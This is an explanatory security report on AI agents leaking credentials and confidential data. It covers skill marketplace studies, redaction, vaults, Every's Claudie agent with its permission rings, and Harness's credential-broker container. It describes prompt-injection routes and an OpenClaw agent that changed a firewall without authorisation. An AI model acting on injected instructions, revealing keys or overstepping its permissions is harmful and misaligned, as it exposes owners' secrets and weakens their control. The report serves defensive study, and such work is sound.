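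Locked settings address the weakness behind CVE-2026-25253. Suwansathit and colleagues found that someone with a stolen gateway token could once have rewritten the list of approved commands through the same channel that runs commands. They recommend a separate channel with stricter authentication for changes to such rules. The shop could go further and keep the sandbox's settings in files owned by a server account that OpenClaw can't use. A stolen token would then not be enough to change them. The write flaw could not have changed them either, because OpenClaw made the misdirected writes with its own permissions. However, an engineer would have to log in to the server for every policy change, whatever the hour.

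Locked settings matter even without an attacker, because an agent may change a limit that keeps it from finishing a task. An OpenClaw agent, for example, altered a firewall without authorisation during a security diagnosis, though no attacker was directing it.

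## Credentials that leak through logs, error messages and replies

An attacker doesn't need to escape from a sandbox or change its settings if the agent hands over a key in an ordinary reply.

Suppose the furniture shop installs a skill that books courier collections. The skill's developer added a line that prints the courier account's key, to check that the program had loaded it, and forgot to remove the line. The skill works, so nobody at the shop looks at the code, and the program prints the key every time the agent books a collection.

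### How a printed key reaches the model

Command-line programs print their results as text. The harness adds everything they print to the model's context, including errors and debug lines, so the courier key ends up there along with the booking number.

If a customer asks why a collection failed, the agent may paste the program's full output, including the key, into its reply. The harness saves the key in the session's transcript, and the agent may copy it into a note in long-term memory. If another company hosts the model, that company also receives the key and may retain it.

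In ordinary software, the same forgotten line would write the key to a log file, and an attacker would have to get into the server to read it. With an agent, an attacker may only need to submit a ticket that the agent reads in the session containing the key, or in a later session that uses the same memory. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a published skill for Google Workspace printed its user's access tokens. The researchers confirmed in a sandbox that instructions hidden in outside content could then extract the tokens.

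Agents also copy keys. *Soei* (2026), a paper on keeping records of what coding agents do, examined 45 real sessions from one developer's work over five months and found text that looked like credentials in 16 of them. The developer had written only 44 of the 1,326 records that contained such text. The rest were the agents' own messages and the arguments they passed to tools. Among the clearest matches, just five tokens appeared 208 times.

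OpenClaw keeps transcripts on disk so that it can resume sessions, and it can index them for the agent's memory. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, the transcripts can contain pasted secrets, file contents and command output, and any program or user with access to the files can read them. GitLab's *GHSA-9q8j-chc7-wpgp* (2026) reports that before version 2026.2.17, OpenClaw created the transcripts with permissions that let other users of the same machine read them.

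### The SkillsMP study

To measure how many skills leak credentials, Chen and colleagues drew a random sample of 17,022 skills from a February 2026 snapshot of SkillsMP, an open marketplace with 170,226 skills. They searched the sampled skills' code and instructions for risky handling of credentials and found 3,156 candidates.

The researchers then ran each candidate in a sandbox with a Claude Code agent and fake keys, each with a unique marker. The agent used the skill three times for an ordinary task and three times with content that hid instructions to reveal the key. The researchers watched the network traffic, files and printed output for the markers and flagged 1,427 skills. Three of the researchers reviewed these by hand and judged 907 harmless because those skills had to send the key somewhere to do their advertised job.

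The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues. Of these skills, 83 were malicious and 437 contained developers' mistakes. Debug lines and similar output accounted for 1,007 issues in 352 skills, or 73.5% of the 1,371 unintentional issues and 59% of all issues. In 107 skills, including some of those 352, developers had written keys directly into the code or documentation, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them.

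According to the paper, 466 of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, but its test results suggest a lower number. In 237 skills, the key leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs, but it did leak when the content was hostile. The other 283 leaked in at least two ordinary runs. The difference matters less for an agent that reads tickets from the public, since some of those tickets will be hostile.

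The researchers reported all 520 skills to SkillsMP, which began acting within 48 hours. The marketplace removed the 83 malicious skills, and developers fixed 91.6% of the cases in which they had written a key into the skill. The paper gives no repair rate for leaks through debug output, the largest group.

Even the repaired cases may not be safe, because the same keys remained in more than 50 forks, which are copies of a project that don't follow later changes to the original. A developer who deletes a key from the code also needs to have the issuing service cancel it.

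### Why a second study found far fewer leaks

Li and colleagues, who found the outdated dependencies on ClawHub, looked for the same mistake in all 48,682 skills there. Their query traced credentials through the code without running it, and flagged 2,511 skills in which a credential might reach printed output. In 433 of these, the lines next to the print command also contained signs of a credential, such as the name of a key. The researchers read all 433 and confirmed only 22 that printed a real secret. Most of the others printed something harmless, such as a web host, the name of a key or a masked preview of one.

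The true number is higher than 22. Another 2,075 flagged skills had no sign of a credential near the print command, but the researchers checked a random 100 of them and found six real leaks. That suggests about 125 in the whole group, though with so small a sample the number could be anywhere from about 60 to 260. In five of the six leaks, the program read the key in one part of the code and printed it in another, so a search around the print command could not have found it.

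| How the researchers counted | Skills that leak through output | Skills examined | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, by running the skills | 352 | 17,022 | 2.1% |
| Li and colleagues, confirmed by reading the code | 22 | 48,682 | 0.05% |
| Li and colleagues, with the estimated further leaks | about 147 | 48,682 | 0.3% |

The first rate is about 46 times the second but only seven times the third, so much of the gap comes from the narrow area that the static search covered.

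Part of the remaining gap comes from what each team counted. Li and colleagues counted a skill only if its own code printed a real secret. Chen and colleagues also counted skills that leaked a key only when the agent read hostile instructions, and their totals imply that at least 152 of the 352 did so. Some of those may also print keys, but if none did, at most 200 skills would be comparable with the ClawHub count. That would be a rate of at most 1.2%, about four times the ClawHub estimate.

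Running a skill also reveals secrets that appear only at run time, such as when a program prints all its settings. The two marketplaces may also differ, and six leaks in a sample of 100 are too few for a precise estimate. Nobody has run both methods on the same skills, so it is unknown how much each cause contributes.

If the furniture shop installed 20 skills at random, the chance that at least one leaked a key would be about 6% at the lower estimate and 34% at the higher one. Even the lower figure is high enough to justify a simple check. Before giving a new skill a real key, the shop can run it with a fake one and search the output for the fake key.

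### Leaks that need no faulty skill

Ordinary commands can print keys too. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from an audit of agent logs in which a debugging command listed the machine's running programs, along with the full command line that had started each one. One of those lines contained a key for a cloud service as a fallback value, and the key stayed in the transcript for later turns. A scanner that looks for a name followed by a value could easily have missed the key because it was inside a longer expression.

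A harmless request can have the same result. Akhond and colleagues used dummy keys to reconstruct a case reported on Reddit. A user asks OpenClaw why a project isn't working, and the agent opens the configuration files because the fault may well be there. Those files also contain keys, which can end up in the agent's answer. If the furniture shop's trainee asked this question in the staff channel, the answer could expose the payment service's key to forty people.

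Some outside services repeat a request's credentials in the errors they return, so the broker that Harness (2026) puts between its agents and outside services also scrubs credentials from the replies.

NVIDIA singles out command-line tools as a risk because they store login tokens in predictable places and readily print them. Its testers found tokens in code repositories and saved command histories. They also got some agents to reveal secrets during what looked like ordinary troubleshooting.

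An agent that can run commands can usually print all its environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Engineers often follow the conventional advice to supply keys this way, so that the keys never have to be on disk. That is reasonable when only the company's own code runs in the environment, but it makes a leak more likely when an agent can run commands there. CVE-2026-44115, one of the Claw Chain flaws, let a harmless-looking command print every variable.

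### Masking keys in the output

The least disruptive remedy is redaction, which replaces anything that looks like a key before the text goes further. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Logging* says that OpenClaw compares text with a list of patterns, such as the prefixes that well-known services put on their keys, and keeps only the first six and last four characters of a long match. Owners could turn most of this off at the time, but the current documentation says that redaction of logs and transcripts is always on and that owners can add patterns for their own systems.

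Patterns catch only keys in a familiar format. If the courier company issues keys that look like ordinary order numbers, OpenClaw won't recognise them unless somebody at the shop adds a pattern. Masking a key in the transcript doesn't protect it if the model has already read the key and sent it to a customer. Both skill studies therefore recommend redacting a program's output before it enters the model's context.

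Redaction at that point can make the agent's tasks fail, because some tasks depend on what kind of value the model is handling. Xia and Park tested this on 200 workflow tasks with four models. The models succeeded in 93.5% to 100% of tasks with the original text, but success fell to 2.5% for every model when generic labels replaced the sensitive values. The labels replaced file paths and other private details as well as keys, so masking only keys would probably reduce success much less.

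Labels that stated each value's type raised success to between 20.5% and 38.5%. In a separate test with such labels, however, 23.5% of 852 planted credentials still leaked, because some keys were split up or embedded in other text, and a reader could piece them together.

SlotGuard, the researchers' own tool, instead gives the model a fake value in the same format as the real one. When a local tool needs the key, SlotGuard restores the real value on the user's machine and keeps it out of the transcript. With SlotGuard, the models completed 89.5% to 100% of the tasks and leaked none of the planted credentials.

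These were artificial tasks with planted secrets, and the researchers don't claim that SlotGuard will detect every key in real work. They also assume that the local tools are trustworthy. SlotGuard mainly keeps keys from the company that hosts the model. Since the real key still passes through the agent's machine, a malicious skill there might be able to take it.

### References and short-lived tokens

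A reference is a setting that names where a key is stored instead of containing the key. OpenClaw supports references for some credentials. If the shop uses one for its Discord token, the agent can read the configuration file while looking for a fault without seeing the token, and an engineer can share the file without exposing it. Keys do leak through configuration files. A survey cited in *Agent Authenticator* (2026) found 24,008 secrets on public GitHub in configuration files for MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools, and 2,117 of them were still valid.

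A reference keeps the key out of the configuration file, but OpenClaw still has to look up the real value to use it. If OpenClaw passes that value to the courier skill, the forgotten debug line will still print it. One of OpenClaw's storage options keeps the values in a separate file, and the agent can still leak them if it can read that file.

Short-lived tokens, which the national agencies also ask for, limit how long a leaked token is useful. NVIDIA advises limiting each token to the current task as well. IETF's *CB4A* (2026), a proposal for a future internet standard, would replace an agent's standing keys with these narrow, temporary credentials.

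Suppose the courier skill receives a token at 3:10 that lasts fifteen minutes and can only book collections. If the skill prints the token, the copies in the transcript and in memory stop working at 3:25. An attacker whose ticket arrives at 3:12 could still use the token for thirteen minutes, but not to download the shop's delivery addresses. Expiry also makes old transcripts much less dangerous, which is especially useful for an agent that keeps them for months.

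But many services don't offer such tokens. An analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, also cited in *Agent Authenticator*, found that 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a common system for giving programs limited access without sharing a password. The shop may therefore have to keep a permanent key for its courier and decide where to put it.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

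An agent can't print a key it never receives. *Caging the Agents* (2026) applies this idea to a group of healthcare agents. An audit had found their keys in start-up scripts, project settings and files that any user of the machine could read. The paper's design moves all the keys to a separate container next to each agent, where a credential broker adds them to approved requests.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a commercial product of this kind, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. All five work for Corvic, which makes the product, and ran the tests in their own account on September 27, 2026.

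Code in the agent's sandbox received the name of a connection to use, but no key. In one experiment, the connection led to GitHub. The code queried GitHub for the user it was logged in as and received a valid response, so the vault had added the key somewhere outside the code's view. The response also showed that the sandbox could reach the network, without which the other results would have meant little.

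The researchers then searched for the key in the sandbox's 20 environment variables, in 12 files where programs often store credentials, and in the request as the code had prepared it. They also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and to OpenAI, which replied that the login details were missing. None of these checks revealed a key. In all, the vault passed 16 of 16 security checks.

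Another connection, to an economic data service, failed because the vault was set to put the key in the request's header, while the service expected it in the web address. No key leaked, and Kenney and colleagues scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure doesn't lower the score of 16 out of 16. At the shop, a failure like this would have stopped the agent from booking a courier until an engineer corrected the setting.

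The experiment is good evidence that the vault kept keys out of the places the researchers searched. It is much weaker evidence that the vault would stop determined attackers, because a company chose the checks for its own product and ran only 16. The websites that return what they receive were never supposed to get a key, so the test doesn't show what happens when a service that should get a key repeats it in an error message. The researchers also didn't test redirects or a compromised destination. They say the most useful next step is a test with an established set of prompt injections.

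A vault leaves some of the risk in place. The paper scores each risk by multiplying likelihood by impact, up to a maximum of 25. With a vault, the score for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many privileges falls only from 20 to 15. At the shop, the false refund for the sofa would still go through, although neither the agent nor the attacker ever sees the key.

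Removal still protects the keys that the shop issues to the agent better than redaction does. It only has to succeed once for each key, while redaction has to catch a key every time it appears, in whatever form. Removal takes more work to set up, and somebody must configure each connection correctly. But a mistake there tends to cause an error that an engineer will notice, whereas nothing looks wrong when redaction misses a key.

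The shop would still need redaction for keys people type themselves. An engineer who pastes a database password into the staff channel during an outage puts it into the agent's context, and a vault can't prevent that. The shop should replace the password as soon as the outage is over. It should also delete transcripts it no longer needs, as OpenClaw's documentation recommends, and replace any long-lived key its agent handled before the vault was in place.

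## Claudie, an always-on agent at a small company

Claudie is an agent at Every, a company that publishes a newsletter about AI, makes software and advises other businesses. It runs on Claude Code around the clock on a dedicated Mac mini, and staff talk to it through Slack. To do its job, Claudie has to read about the business of the consulting team's clients, which include hedge funds, media companies and tech companies. A vault can't hide this information from Claudie the way it can hide a courier company's key.

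### What Claudie does

Claudie started as a project manager for Natalia Quintero, Every's head of consulting. In Every's *Transcript* of a podcast interview from early 2026, Quintero says she used to spend 10 to 15 hours a week on project management and now spends about one. Much of the work was copying out who had attended which training session, what the team had promised on a call and which deliverables were still open. Claudie collects these details from email, calendars, shared files and meeting transcripts and enters them in each client's dashboard. Claudie took about half an hour to set up a new client.

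The team scrapped three versions of Claudie before it had one that worked. By the end of March, the team was trying out two more agents, which would bring it to four people and three agents, according to Every's *What I Learned Onboarding Our AI Project Manager* (2026). Claudie has since become the consulting team's "chief of staff". It has its own email address and social media accounts, access to Google Workspace, and a browser with logged-in sessions. It runs some jobs on a schedule, writes and runs code, and takes messages from people across the company.

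### Full access first, cuts later

Every says it gave Claudie this much access on purpose, because that was the fastest way to learn what the agent could do. The team then decided which abilities it could give up to make the system harder to exploit. During the interview, Quintero started Claude Code with its permission checks off and said, "I wouldn't recommend this to our enterprise clients."

Nityesh Agarwal, the engineer who built Claudie, has also published *Always-On AI Infrastructure*, a general setup guide for agents of this kind. It doesn't describe Claudie's own settings, but it shows how much access such an agent can have from the start. In the guide's setup, the owner lets the agent run administrator commands without a password, gives it access to the whole disk and leaves disk encryption off. The Mac has to be able to restart by itself at night, and with encryption on it would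 stop after a power cut until somebody typed a password. The owner also turns on automatic login, so a thief who took the Mac could read its files.

Every advises other companies to start with full access too and then cut back. A reasonable argument for this is that a team learns which permissions its agent uses by watching it work. If the team guesses beforehand, it may block something essential and leave something dangerous open.

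But this order exposes real client data when the defences are weakest. Every itself describes access as a setup decision that is "difficult to change after the fact". If the team stops sharing a mailbox, the agent's notes and transcripts may still contain copies of the emails. The six-agency guide from May instead recommends starting with low-risk tasks and minimal privileges. A company could probably learn most of the same lessons by giving the agent full access to a test mailbox and some invented clients, then adding real accounts one at a time.

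### Why colleagues worry the team more than attackers

According to Every, an agent like Claudie faces three threats. The first is backdoored packages, such as the March version of Axios. The second is hostile text in emails, social media posts or documents. The third is a colleague who asks an ordinary question and gets an answer containing private information.

Every considers this kind of accidental disclosure the most likely risk in day-to-day work because it doesn't need an attacker. Claudie has sensitive data, talks to people with different levels of clearance, and by default tries to help whoever asks.

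Other workplace assistants have a similar problem. Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, but security experts quoted in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) say the problem is how much they have permission to see. Claudie's problem is harder because it can become a confused deputy. Google checks the permissions of Claudie's account, not those of the person asking, so Claudie could reveal files that person isn't allowed to see.

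Models are also poorly prepared to serve several people at once. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers mostly train them on conversations with a single user. When several people write to one agent, the software usually merges their messages into one user's input, with a name in front of each. The researchers tested 26 models on multi-user tasks. In one, the model guarded information such as a salary database, which a human resources director was allowed to see but an engineer was not. Some of the simulated users lied about their authority. Privacy violations increased as conversations went on.

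Agents also leak information when they summarise meetings, a task closer to Claudie's daily work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues that found leakage rates of roughly 40% when agents summarised meetings between several parties, even with explicit privacy instructions. Claudie has other safeguards and may run on a better model, so its rate could be much lower. Still, both studies support Every's view that an agent can leak information without anybody attacking it.

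### Emails from a false chief executive

Attackers found Claudie's email address even though Every had never made it public. They sent several emails impersonating Dan Shipper, the chief executive, with subject lines such as "URGENT RESPONSE!!!" and requests to get in touch at once. Claudie identified each one as fraudulent and moved it to spam.

This is encouraging but weak evidence that Claudie can resist an attack. The emails were crude, and an ordinary spam filter might have caught them. A careful attacker would copy Shipper's style and mention a real client. Every also says it has seen attempts to make the agent forward client information by email, but it doesn't describe them or say how many attempts of either kind it has seen.

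Claudie can't send email or open links in emails, so Every doesn't rely on its judgement here. If Claudie had believed the person impersonating Shipper, it would have done much less harm than an unrestricted agent could have.

### Least access and blocks in code

Every arranges its defences in four layers: least access, programmatic blocks, prompt rules and observability. Each layer is less reliable but more flexible than the one before it.

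Least access means Claudie has its own accounts and sees only what people share with it. Every advises sharing individual documents and emails instead of a manager's whole inbox. Every rates this layer as the most reliable because nobody can persuade an agent to reveal a file it never received. It is also the least flexible layer, since the agent either has the file or doesn't. An agent that maintains client dashboards needs to see client data, so least access can't control which colleagues see that data through the agent. Every also recommends limiting the agent's access to keys by keeping them in a separate service.

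Programmatic blocks are ordinary code that refuses any request or tool call that breaks a rule. Every rates them high on reliability and low on flexibility, because the code can allow or refuse an action but can't weigh the circumstances. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules itself, and instructions in a prompt don't change what it allows.

When a Slack message arrives, a small program looks up the sender's Slack ID before doing anything else, including starting Claude. If it doesn't recognise the ID, it drops the message without replying, so an impostor learns nothing about the system. Unlike the impostor "Chris" who fooled the OpenClaw agent Ash, somebody with a new Slack account under the name "Dan Shipper" would never reach the model. The check wouldn't help if somebody stole a real colleague's account.

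The program also uses the ID to set the session's permissions. For anyone who isn't an administrator, it chooses a mode that, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, denies every tool call that would otherwise need a person's approval, and it blocks the tools for reading email, calendars, session logs and configuration files.

Administrators get a mode that skips permission prompts and most safety checks. Anthropic warns that this mode "offers no protection against prompt injection or unintended actions" and recommends it only for isolated environments such as containers and virtual machines. A dedicated Mac mini separates Claudie from the staff's computers, but it is hardly isolated, because it has client data and a logged-in browser. Every uses the restricted mode for jobs that browse social media or process incoming email. But an administrator can still ask Claudie to read a hostile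 document, and the session that reads it will have the widest permissions.

### Access rings in the prompt

At the start of each conversation, Every loads a permissions document into Claudie's context. The document sorts people into rings, and each ring has all the restrictions of the rings inside it, plus more.

| Ring | Who is in it | What the document forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone | Contact with anyone outside the company; revealing credentials; running scripts that arrive through injected text |
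| 1 | Administrators | Nothing further |
| 2 | Core team | Email, calendars, session logs and changes to access rules |
| 3 | Wider company | Also client data, consulting operations and Google Workspace |
| Outside the rings | Unrecognised people | Everything; the sender check ignores them |

A profile for each colleague adds exceptions set by administrators, the colleague's own preferences, and Claudie's notes. The document also covers cases that depend on what an answer contains, with rules that would be hard to write as code. Claudie should move a sensitive reply from a public channel to a private message, avoid sharing one person's conversations with another, and ask an administrator when it is unsure.

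Every rates this layer's reliability as moderate, since injected text can override the rules and a complicated conversation can confuse the model. It adds that prompt rules get stronger with each new model, while the other layers don't improve on their own. Claudie reads the rules at the start of a conversation, though, and the results from Yang and colleagues suggest that a model may follow them less reliably after many messages from several people.

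### What the logs can catch

Observability, the last layer, means recording what Claudie does so that people can inspect it. The company, Every, logs each tool call, command and package installation. Administrators can also read the model's written reasoning, which may show whether an injected instruction influenced the model or whether the model recognised the attack.

This layer catches a leak only if somebody reads the log, so Every overstates its value by saying it "prevents nothing but catches everything". Every doesn't say how often anyone reads the log. In its own table, Every gives the layer the lowest reliability because detection comes after the fact. Every also doesn't say whether Claudie can alter its logs, which operators should prevent, according to the six-agency guide.

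The logs are most useful for catching near misses. If the reasoning shows that Claudie considered including a client's budget in a reply and then left it out, the team can tighten the rule before a leak happens. Every expects the first leaks to involve less sensitive data, which would give the team some warning, but more sensitive data could leak first.

### A request for a client's figures

Suppose an editor at Every who isn't on the consulting team is writing about AI in finance. She asks Claudie in a public Slack channel how much a hedge fund client spent on training this year.

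Least access would stop the request if nobody had shared the figure with Claudie. But Claudie maintains the client's dashboard, so it probably has the figure.

The sender check recognises the editor's Slack ID and starts a session with restricted permissions. The block on email tools keeps Claudie from finding the figure if it is only in an email, but the blocks may not help if it is in a dashboard. The code Every has published divides people only into administrators and everybody else, so the editor gets the same mode as a core team member, who is allowed to see client data. As far as that code shows, only the prompt distinguishes the editor from the core team member.

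The permissions document puts the editor in ring 3, which has no access to client data, so Claudie should refuse to answer. If a core team member asks the same question in the same channel, Claudie should answer in a private message, because the editor and everyone else can read the channel.

If Claudie mistakenly posts the figure, the log will show what it read and why it answered. An administrator can delete the message and tighten the rule, but colleagues may already have seen the figure.

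Every judges such cases by what guards against them. If a programmatic control stops an action, it counts as a non-threat. If only the prompt and the logs cover it, it is a "known risk", acceptable when the result wouldn't be catastrophic. If nothing covers it, it is a gap to fix or knowingly accept. The editor's question seems to be a known risk, yet Every also calls sharing confidential client information with the wrong person "a serious offense". Every's defense against its most likely threat therefore depends largely on a layer that it rates as only moderately reliable.

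The team could move this decision into code by keeping client dashboards in a separate account that the sender check opens only for the core team. Claudie then could not answer the editor's question, however she worded it. It also could not use its judgement when she had a good reason to ask, so someone on the core team would have to help her.

### No outgoing email for anyone

Every treats sending email as Claudie's most dangerous action, because one message could leak the entire client database. The permissions document forbids it, Claude Code blocks the tool for it, and a script checks each command before it runs and blocks any that would send, reply to or forward an email. The script applies to administrators too. Every says all three safeguards would have to fail independently before an email got out.

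In return, the company gives up much of a chief of staff's job. Claudie can record that Quintero promised a client some materials, but it can't send them, chase a late reply, confirm the time of a training session or answer a client who writes at night. The ban on outside contact holds even if a supervisor asks for an exception. Claudie can still draft text for a colleague to check and send, so the work mostly still gets done, but more slowly.

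Every says it trades away "some business value" but doesn't estimate how much. The figures for time saved come from March or earlier, and the guide has no figures for the time Claudie saves under the tighter rules. The loss may be modest because the original savings came from maintaining dashboards, which doesn't require emailing clients. The same block would remove much more of the value of the furniture shop's agent, since answering customers is a large part of its work.

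The block is also incomplete, even with the three safeguards. The script looks for particular text in a command, and Anthropic warns that rules based on command text may miss the same program when it runs in a different form. Every says that only a manual edit to a settings file on the Mac can remove the script, but in the mode that administrators' sessions use, Claude Code lets the model write to protected folders, including the one that normally holds this file. Unless Every has locked the file in some other way, hostile text that Claudie reads for an administrator might lead it to make the edit itself.

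Email is also only one way for data to leave, and Every's guide doesn't mention the limits on network destinations that NVIDIA recommends.

### A thread that keeps an administrator's rights

Every admits two gaps, one of which comes from how Claudie handles Slack threads. Every's *What If Slack Was Your AI Command Center* (2026) describes Agarwal's personal agent, which has the same general setup. A new message in a channel starts a new Claude Code session, and a reply in the thread resumes that session.

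Claudie's program checks the sender when it starts the process. Suppose Quintero, an administrator, asks Claudie in a thread to summarise a client's emails, and a colleague then replies with his own question. The colleague may inherit her permissions until the process ends. OpenClaw's long tasks had the same weakness.

Checking the sender of every message would fix the permissions, but the session's context would still contain the emails that Claudie read for Quintero. The colleague could ask about those without using any blocked tool. Starting a fresh session whenever someone with lower clearance joins the thread would be safer, but Claudie would lose the earlier conversation, which is often what the colleague wants to ask about.

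### A browser that only the prompt restrains

The other gap is in the browser. The prompt prohibits Claudie from posting, sending messages or changing accounts through the browser for non-administrators, but no code enforces this. Every says Claude Code would block the posting tool if a hostile tweet contained instructions to publish Claudie's keys. But if the browser is logged in to the same account, Claudie might be able to post without that tool. If the browser is also logged in to webmail, Claudie might be able to get around the email block.

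Every could block the browser for these sessions, but then Claudie couldn't look things up for most of the company. A second browser with no logins would let Claudie read public pages but not post from Every's accounts. This browser would still need limits on where it can connect.

Every found both gaps by checking Claudie against its own framework, and publishing them makes its account more believable. But the account comes from the engineer who maintains Claudie, at a company that advises others on agents and offers hosted ones. It includes no outside test, no count of near misses and no rate at which Claudie wrongly refuses colleagues. An outside tester could measure some of this by using an ordinary ring 3 account to ask for client data in many ways, including late in long threads. The test should also include legitimate requests, because otherwise an agent that refused everything would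 get a perfect privacy score.

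## Harness, where the agent never holds a real credential

Every's protection against its most likely threat depends on Claudie's model following a prompt. In July 2026, Harness, a company whose platform builds, tests and releases software, published a design in which the main protections work however the model behaves. (The company's name is unrelated to the general term for the software around a model.)

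Harness' *Autonomous Worker Agents* introduces the agents that this design protects. They run as steps in a delivery pipeline, the automated sequence that takes a code change through testing to release. Suppose the furniture shop adds one to its pipeline. An engineer submits a change on Friday evening and a test fails. The agent reads the code and the error, writes a fix and proposes it for review. Like the shop's operations agent, it starts in response to an event and works unattended, but it stops when the pipeline run ends.

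### Assuming the attacker is already in

Harness says it built its first internal agent the usual way, with the model, tools and secrets together. Its engineers then looked at what the agent read all day, which included web pages, the results of earlier tool calls and README files that explain how to set up software. A README might include an instruction to save all the environment settings to a file. The model follows it because it looks like an ordinary setup step, and any keys among the settings end up in the file.

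Harness therefore assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and can run any code with the agent's permissions. It then examines which actions the operating system, file system and network would still block.

Under this assumption, the design doesn't depend on how well the model resists injection. A team that relies on the model has to decide whether a failure rate of 2.87% or 0.41% is acceptable, while Harness plans as if the rate were 100%. Harness also scans prompts and replies for injected instructions, but it calls this scanning the only probabilistic part of its system and doesn't rely on it alone.

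### Four layers in one container

The first layer is the image, the template the container starts from. Harness removes the compiler, the package manager and common network tools. It also clears the settings that let certain programs run with administrator rights no matter who starts them. An attacker who gets in has few tools for building an attack, and the agent can't install a backdoored package in the usual way. The image apparently still contains a scripting language, since Harness mentions blocking tricks that use one, so the attacker can still write programs.

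An agent that repairs code may need some of the missing tools. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the agents in GitHub's pipelines hold no secrets but keep their compilers. GitHub gives the agents a read-only view of the machine's existing tools and hides selected folders, which it calls a "fundamental trade-off between security and utility". Harness lets customers add tools to its image, so the shop can put a compiler back if its tests need one. That weakens the first layer but leaves the other three in place.

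The second layer separates the programs inside the container. The agent, the credential broker and the network proxy each run as a different user without administrator rights. The container starts with administrator rights so it can set the file permissions and network rules, then permanently gives up those rights. The kernel blocks the agent from opening the folder of secrets, and the agent can't read the broker's source code either.

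The third layer is the broker, which holds the real keys. The fourth is the proxy, which is the only way out of the container and allows traffic only to listed hosts. The agent's network settings point to the proxy, and a guard program checks the agent's commands and file writes for attempts to get around it. A firewall rule in the kernel also rejects any connection by the agent that bypasses the proxy.

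The firewall rule matters more than the guard because the guard has to recognise a bypass from the text of a command. OpenClaw's list of approved commands failed several times because it relied on the same method. But Harness says the firewall rule turns on only "wherever the runner can grant it". The runner is the system that executes the pipeline, and the shop would need to check that its own runner can grant the rule. Otherwise, only the agent's settings and the guard keep its traffic on the approved path.

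The layers are less independent than Harness suggests when it compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. A different mechanism enforces each layer, but the separate users, the protected folder and the firewall rule all depend on the same Linux kernel, so an attacker who took over the kernel could defeat all three at once.

GitHub and the healthcare design in *Caging the Agents* isolate the keys further by keeping them in separate containers from the agent. The healthcare design also runs its agents under gVisor, a program that intercepts their requests to the kernel. This adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a connection and makes sequential file reads 20% to 40% slower. *Caging the Agents* reports that neither delay meaningfully affected its agents' response times, but an agent that reads a large codebase might be affected more.

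### One request, from placeholder to reply

Suppose the failed test concerns delivery prices, and the agent has to query the courier company's service, which requires a key.

1. **Replacing the key.** The shop's engineers have listed the courier key in the pipeline under its normal name. Before the agent starts, the container recognises the key as a secret and moves it to the broker's store. It puts a unique placeholder in the agent's environment instead.
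2. **Making the request.** The agent writes an ordinary request with the placeholder where the key belongs. It sends the request to the broker at an address inside the container.
3. **Checking the destination.** The broker accepts each placeholder for only one host, in this case the courier's. If the request is for any other host, the broker refuses to add the key.
4. **Inserting the real key.** The broker swaps the placeholder for the key and sends the request out through the proxy.
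5. **Cleaning the reply.** If the courier's service repeats the key in an error message, the broker removes it before passing the reply to the agent.

A skill with a forgotten debug line would now print only the placeholder. An attacker who persuaded the agent to reveal its keys in the chat, a method that worked for NVIDIA's testers even against strict egress limits, would also get only the placeholder. The placeholder is useless outside the container because the courier's service doesn't recognise it.

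Some cloud services need a signed request instead of a key in the header. For these, the broker imitates the metadata service, the internal address where cloud machines normally get their credentials, and creates short-lived ones on demand.

The weak point is the first step, in which the container recognises secrets by the names of their environment variables. This means a new service usually needs no extra code, but if an engineer gives the courier key an unusual name, the container could leave the real key in the agent's environment. Redaction has a similar problem with keys in unfamiliar formats, but the shop can fix the problem with variable names by following a naming rule. The swap also covers only environment variables, so the agent can still read a password that someone has committed to the shop's code repository.

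Removing a key from an error message is easier than general redaction because the broker knows exactly which key it inserted. The broker could still miss a key that the service returns in an encoded or shortened form, and Harness does not describe any of the release tests it lists as covering this case.

### Replaying an old breach

To test the design, Harness logged in as the agent and repeated the steps of a real breach inside its own image. The original exploit had a severity score of 9.0. Harness doesn't name the breach or link to an account of it, so outsiders can't check how closely the replay matched the original.

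In the original, the attacker obtained 709 environment variables, including database passwords and service tokens. The same step against the hardened image returned 33 variables and no usable credentials. Harness then reports five further attempts:

| What the testers tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the broker's secret files | File permissions blocked it |
| Use a captured placeholder with the attacker's own host | The broker refused because the host was wrong |
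| Reach the attacker's host without the proxy, in eight ways | None of the eight got out |
| Get new credentials from the cloud metadata service | The address was not on the allowlist |
| Reach other hosts that nobody had approved | The proxy blocked them by default |

None of the 33 remaining environment variables was a usable credential, which matters more than the drop from 709. The count depends on the system's configuration, and another container with 33 variables could expose 33 passwords. Harness in one place calls the 709 variables "live secrets", but programs also keep ordinary settings in environment variables.

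The network result is also useful, since a single way around the proxy would have let data out. But the company tested its own product against a known attack, so its engineers could prepare for each step. An attacker who had studied this image might instead look for a flaw in the broker, which has to process whatever the agent sends it, and none of the reported attempts did that. A test by an outside team with time to try its own methods would provide much stronger evidence.

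### Security checks that can stop a release

Harness runs the replay again before every release of the image, along with eight other checks. The other checks test, for example, whether the agent's environment contains only placeholders, whether the broker refuses the wrong host, and whether the image has known vulnerabilities. If any check fails, Harness doesn't publish the image.

These checks suit an operations team because an update can remove a protection without anyone noticing. If a developer accidentally makes the broker's folder readable, everything still works. A check that runs with the agent's permissions and tries to read the folder would catch the mistake. The checks find only the failures that someone thought to test for, but each newly discovered attack can become another check. They run on Harness's image, so a company that adds its own tools should repeat them on the modified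 image.

A shared image also helps keep several agents consistent. *Caging the Agents* describes nine agents on separate machines whose software versions and security controls had come to differ. If even one machine is missed when the others are secured, an attacker can target it.

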